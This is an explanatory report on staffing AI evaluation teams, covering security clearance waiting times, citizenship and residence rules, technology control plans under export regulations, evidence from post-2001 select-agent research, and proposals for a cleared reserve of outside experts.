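Contractors' staff seem to wait longer. ClearanceJobs reports an official average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance: 20 to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. This average includes the slowest cases, which partly explains why it is higher than 148 days. More than half of the wait comes after the investigation, so faster record checks alone would not remove it. Industry representatives complained about slower decisions in March, according to NISPPAC (2026), a committee that advises the government on contractors' security.

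These numbers are approximate. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found that the government's data on clearance times are not reliable enough for proper oversight.

### A team of ten that loses two people a year

The average number of empty posts is the number of departures per year multiplied by each replacement's wait in years. If two people leave each year and each replacement waits 148 days, the team has an average of 2 × 148/365, or about 0.8, empty posts. The last column of the table assumes that people leave at random times.

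| Wait for each replacement | Days | Posts empty on average | Chance that two or more are empty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US preliminary decision | 24 | 0.1 | 1% |
| US target for a final decision | 75 | 0.4 | 6% |
| UK target for most DV cases | 95 | 0.5 | 10% |
| US high-risk cases, early 2026 | 148 | 0.8 | 20% |
| US contractors, Top Secret | 243 | 1.3 | 38% |

The table assumes that the team finds a replacement on the day somebody leaves. Three months of advertising and interviews would add another half a post to the shortage. If one candidate in five gave up at the end of a 148-day wait and the team had to start again, the average wait would grow to 185 days and the shortage to a full post.

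The effect of losing 8% of a team depends on who leaves. If one of two virologists leaves, the other has nobody on the team to check a new scoring guide or approve an export from the virology compartment. Short access lists make this worse, because a colleague from another compartment can't simply step in.

The preliminary decisions in the first row let people start work before the full process ends. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) reports that about 80% of American workers undergoing vetting don't have to wait for the final decision, though only about half of agencies had supplied data the previous quarter. A new evaluator who starts early may not have access to classified files, but could spend the wait writing publishable questions or building software. Under the UK institute's DV rule, a candidate for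 the chemical and biological team may not be able to start at all.

A team can also hire ahead of need. With a 148-day wait, keeping eleven vetted people for ten posts would cover the average shortage for the price of one more salary. This is harder for an agency that needs to hire many people at once. In September, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that number for the main US civilian cyber defence agency, which was rebuilding after staff cuts.

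### Who cannot apply

Citizenship and residence rules exclude different people. A Canadian virologist who has worked in Maryland for 20 years can't join the US testing center, which employs only citizens, but one who became a US citizen last month can. A British virologist who has just returned from seven years in Boston couldn't join the UK institute, which requires five years' residence in the last ten, although she may know the field better than candidates who stayed.

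Data on AI researchers suggest that a citizens-only rule excludes many of the best candidates. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, that about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. They also cite MacroPolo, a research group that tracks AI talent, which found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

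Neither figure measures citizenship. Some of the 70% have since become Americans, and a few are Americans who studied abroad. If half of them are now citizens, the rule would still exclude 35% of leading researchers. The figures also describe people who build AI systems, but a biology evaluation team includes virologists and chemists too, who may have a different mix of nationalities.

A nationality rule can quickly disrupt a company. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, including people inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and barred its own foreign employees from the models. For the 18 days until the department lifted the restriction on 30 June, even a carefully vetted foreign evaluator at the company could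 not have tested either model.

### Limiting what people can reach

Khawam and Schnabel want companies to limit what foreign staff can access by using a technology control plan, a written set of rules on who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have used such plans for decades.

The plans exist because of the "deemed export" rule. American export regulations treat showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which may require a licence. The regulations do not require every company to have a plan, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes six elements it looks for in one and can make a plan's safeguards a condition of a licence. An evaluation team could meet the six elements as follows.

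| Element | What a biology evaluation team might do |
| --- | --- |
| Management commitment | Have a senior manager sign the plan and fund it |
| Physical security | Run models without safeguards only in a locked room |
| Information security | Restrict logins and record every prompt and output |
| Personnel screening | Match the depth of checks to each person's access |
| Training | Teach staff to recognise output that might be controlled |
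| Self-evaluation | Compare the access lists with the plan every year |

The State Department's separate rules for military technology contain a stricter requirement. Section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) lets foreign companies that lawfully hold American defence technology share it with employees of other nationalities on certain conditions. Unless the employee has a clearance from the host government, the company must screen for "substantive contacts" with listed countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with their officials. It must also have a written plan that covers this screening and keep the screening records for five years. The section applies to foreign companies, but Khawam and Schnabel think it is a good model for American laboratories because the screening covers conduct as well as nationality.

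Under a graded scheme like RAND's, the depth of vetting would match each person's access. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who run chemical, biological or hacking evaluations would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who can move model weights or switch off safeguards would face something close to a security clearance investigation. This would let a company keep most foreign employees in most jobs.

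Listing stored files and deciding who may open them works less well for evaluators, because a model without safeguards can produce controlled information that nobody has written down before. Khawam and Schnabel therefore recommend logging all inputs to and outputs from internal models. The logs would help investigators after a leak, but a biology team's logs would also contain hazardous transcripts, which the team would have to protect as carefully as its scoring guides.

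Exceptions in the export regulations let companies share some technology with citizens of partner countries without a licence, but none does the same for Chinese citizens. Each licence application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work while it is pending. Under the military rules, the government's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. Since a company cannot always predict which set of rules an answer will fall under, Khawam and Schnabel accept that it may have to keep Chinese nationals out of some weapons-related evaluations. A control plan may therefore let a Chinese researcher keep their job at the company but not join the evaluation team.

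California's employment law also makes vetting harder. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant must describe the inquiry to the applicant, who can ask for a copy of the report. A counter-intelligence specialist told a Senate committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they would have to show the assessment to the person they suspect. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation on access. The applicant would then have little chance to correct a mistake.

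This case for control plans rests on long practice in other industries and includes no figures on how many leaks the plans have prevented. The plans are designed to keep technology from foreign countries, so they would not stop an American evaluator with a grievance. Ordinary published science mostly falls outside export controls, so a team that relied on publishable questions would have much less to put in a plan.

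### Pathogen research after 2001

The best-measured precedent for these costs is American research on dangerous pathogens. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred certain categories of people from possessing listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 added registration, FBI checks and security rules for laboratories. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) examines the scientific record for signs that these laws damaged research.

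Researchers analysed papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus from before and after 2002. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that the laws did not restrict. They counted papers, authors, new authors and papers written jointly by different organisations, and compared the number of papers with the research money awarded. They also separated anthrax work that needed live, virulent bacteria from work that didn't.

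| Measure | Change after 2002 |
| --- | --- |
| Papers and authors per year | Increased |
| New authors entering the field | Increased |
| Turnover of authors | Increased, but not for *Klebsiella* |
| Joint papers between organisations | Increased for both pathogens |
| Joint papers between US and foreign scientists | Increased for Ebola, fell for anthrax work that did not need live, virulent bacteria |
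| Cost per paper | Roughly two to five times as high |

Dias and colleagues found more newcomers and more collaboration overall under the laws, the opposite of what would be expected if the laws had driven scientists away. Research also did not concentrate in a few gatekeeper institutions. But authors came and went more quickly, so the field may have lost experience.

The fall in foreign collaboration on some anthrax work is odd because the laws restricted that part of the research least. The study does not establish why it happened, but scientists may have avoided foreign partners to be safe, even where they had no legal need to. Similarly, strict rules on an evaluation team's virology scoring guides might make staff reluctant to discuss harmless chemistry questions with a university.

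The rise in cost is the hardest result to interpret, because the government greatly increased its spending on biodefence after the anthrax letters. If funding for a pathogen rises fivefold and the number of papers doubles, each paper costs two and a half times as much, even if no rule has changed. Some of the money would have gone on buildings and training, which produce papers only years later. The comparison with *Klebsiella* makes a general trend in biology a less likely cause, but it can't separate the effect of the laws from that of the money, because both changed for the same pathogens at about the same time.

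Vetting was only one of the new requirements. Laboratories also had to register, secure their buildings, keep inventories and prepare for inspections, so the FBI's database check was probably a small part of the burden. An evaluation team has no laboratory stocks to guard, but DV is a much heavier check than the FBI's, so the fivefold figure is a poor forecast for such a team and could be too high or too low. The study does show that a field can grow and recruit under tighter security when its funding grows too.

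### Few experts and competing pay

The pathogen laboratories recruited newcomers with years of new funding, whereas evaluation teams often need established experts for a few weeks. Fifty-seven virologists produced the 322 questions in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, fewer than six each. If a clearance rule had excluded half of them, the rest would have had to write eleven or twelve each, and fewer people would have been available to catch errors.

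An expert on a short contract can wait far longer for clearance than the job lasts. A virologist who agrees to review scoring guides for three weeks might wait 148 days, and must go through the whole investigation for a job that pays little and may never lead to a publication. A team could keep such experts by having them cleared once and bringing them back every year, which would spread the wait over several contracts.

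Permanent staff are expensive too. The AI Security Institute offers £65,000 to £145,000 on its chemical and biological team. The top salary combines £76,475 in base pay with a technical allowance of £68,525. Even that is only about the bottom of the usual range that AI firms have offered former intelligence officers for counter-intelligence jobs. Those jobs are different, but the same firms also hire evaluators.

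Clearance can increase competition for staff. ClearanceJobs describes an industry that already competes aggressively for cleared workers, so a government team that sponsors a virologist through a long investigation may make that person more attractive to contractors. A developer that wants someone to work with government testers would also gain from hiring a person who already has a clearance. The team might then lose three people a year instead of the two in the earlier calculation, which would raise the average shortage at a 148-day wait from 0.8 posts to 1.2.

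### Experts needed within days

A team can also suddenly need more staff. If a developer found that an unreleased model answered questions that every earlier model had failed, the government might want ten more virologists to examine the transcripts that week, but ordinary clearance would take months.

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a report from the Institute for Law & AI, studies how the US government could bring in outside specialists during an AI emergency, so its findings apply better to emergency testing than to routine evaluation. Based on interviews with people in government, industry, universities and nonprofits, it finds that most of the necessary expertise is outside government and that even the faster hiring routes usually take three to six months. Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence can take from six months to over a year.

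Each of the three most promising hiring routes has a drawback. The first lets agencies borrow staff and share their salary costs, but not from for-profit companies, where many of the experts work. The second lets agencies appoint outside experts, including people from companies, but those experts can't do the work of regular employees. The third allows a wider range of work but has no way to share salary costs, so a specialist may have to accept a large pay cut.

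Conflict-of-interest rules are another barrier. Many AI specialists own shares or options in their employers, and few would sell them for a few weeks of public service. The rules are useful, though, because an engineer with shares in a developer has a reason to play down an alarming result about its model. Rules on past drug use may also exclude or discourage people, particularly from Silicon Valley. LawAI suggests shorter periods of scrutiny, or waivers for people who pose little risk.

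LawAI's main proposal is a national AI reserve corps, a pool of specialists whom the government would clear in advance and train together. Reservists would serve for short periods, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. NIST, the White House, the Department of Energy or the Department of Homeland Security could host the corps. LawAI also recommends wider use of interim clearances, and retainer contracts under which outside experts agree in advance to start work as soon as they are needed.

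The pool would have to be much larger than the number of people needed. If each reservist had a 40% chance of being free in a given week, the government would need about 33 virologists to be 90% sure of getting ten. It would have to keep all 33 cleared for years, and most would never see an emergency. That may still be much cheaper than hiring them permanently, which LawAI thinks would cost too much even if federal pay limits allowed it.

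However, LawAI expects companies to resist lending reservists during a crisis, when those people are most valuable to them. The developer whose model caused the alarm would need its own biologists, and its rivals would be busy checking whether their models could do the same. Reservists at universities would probably be easier to call on, and fewer of them would own shares in the company under examination.
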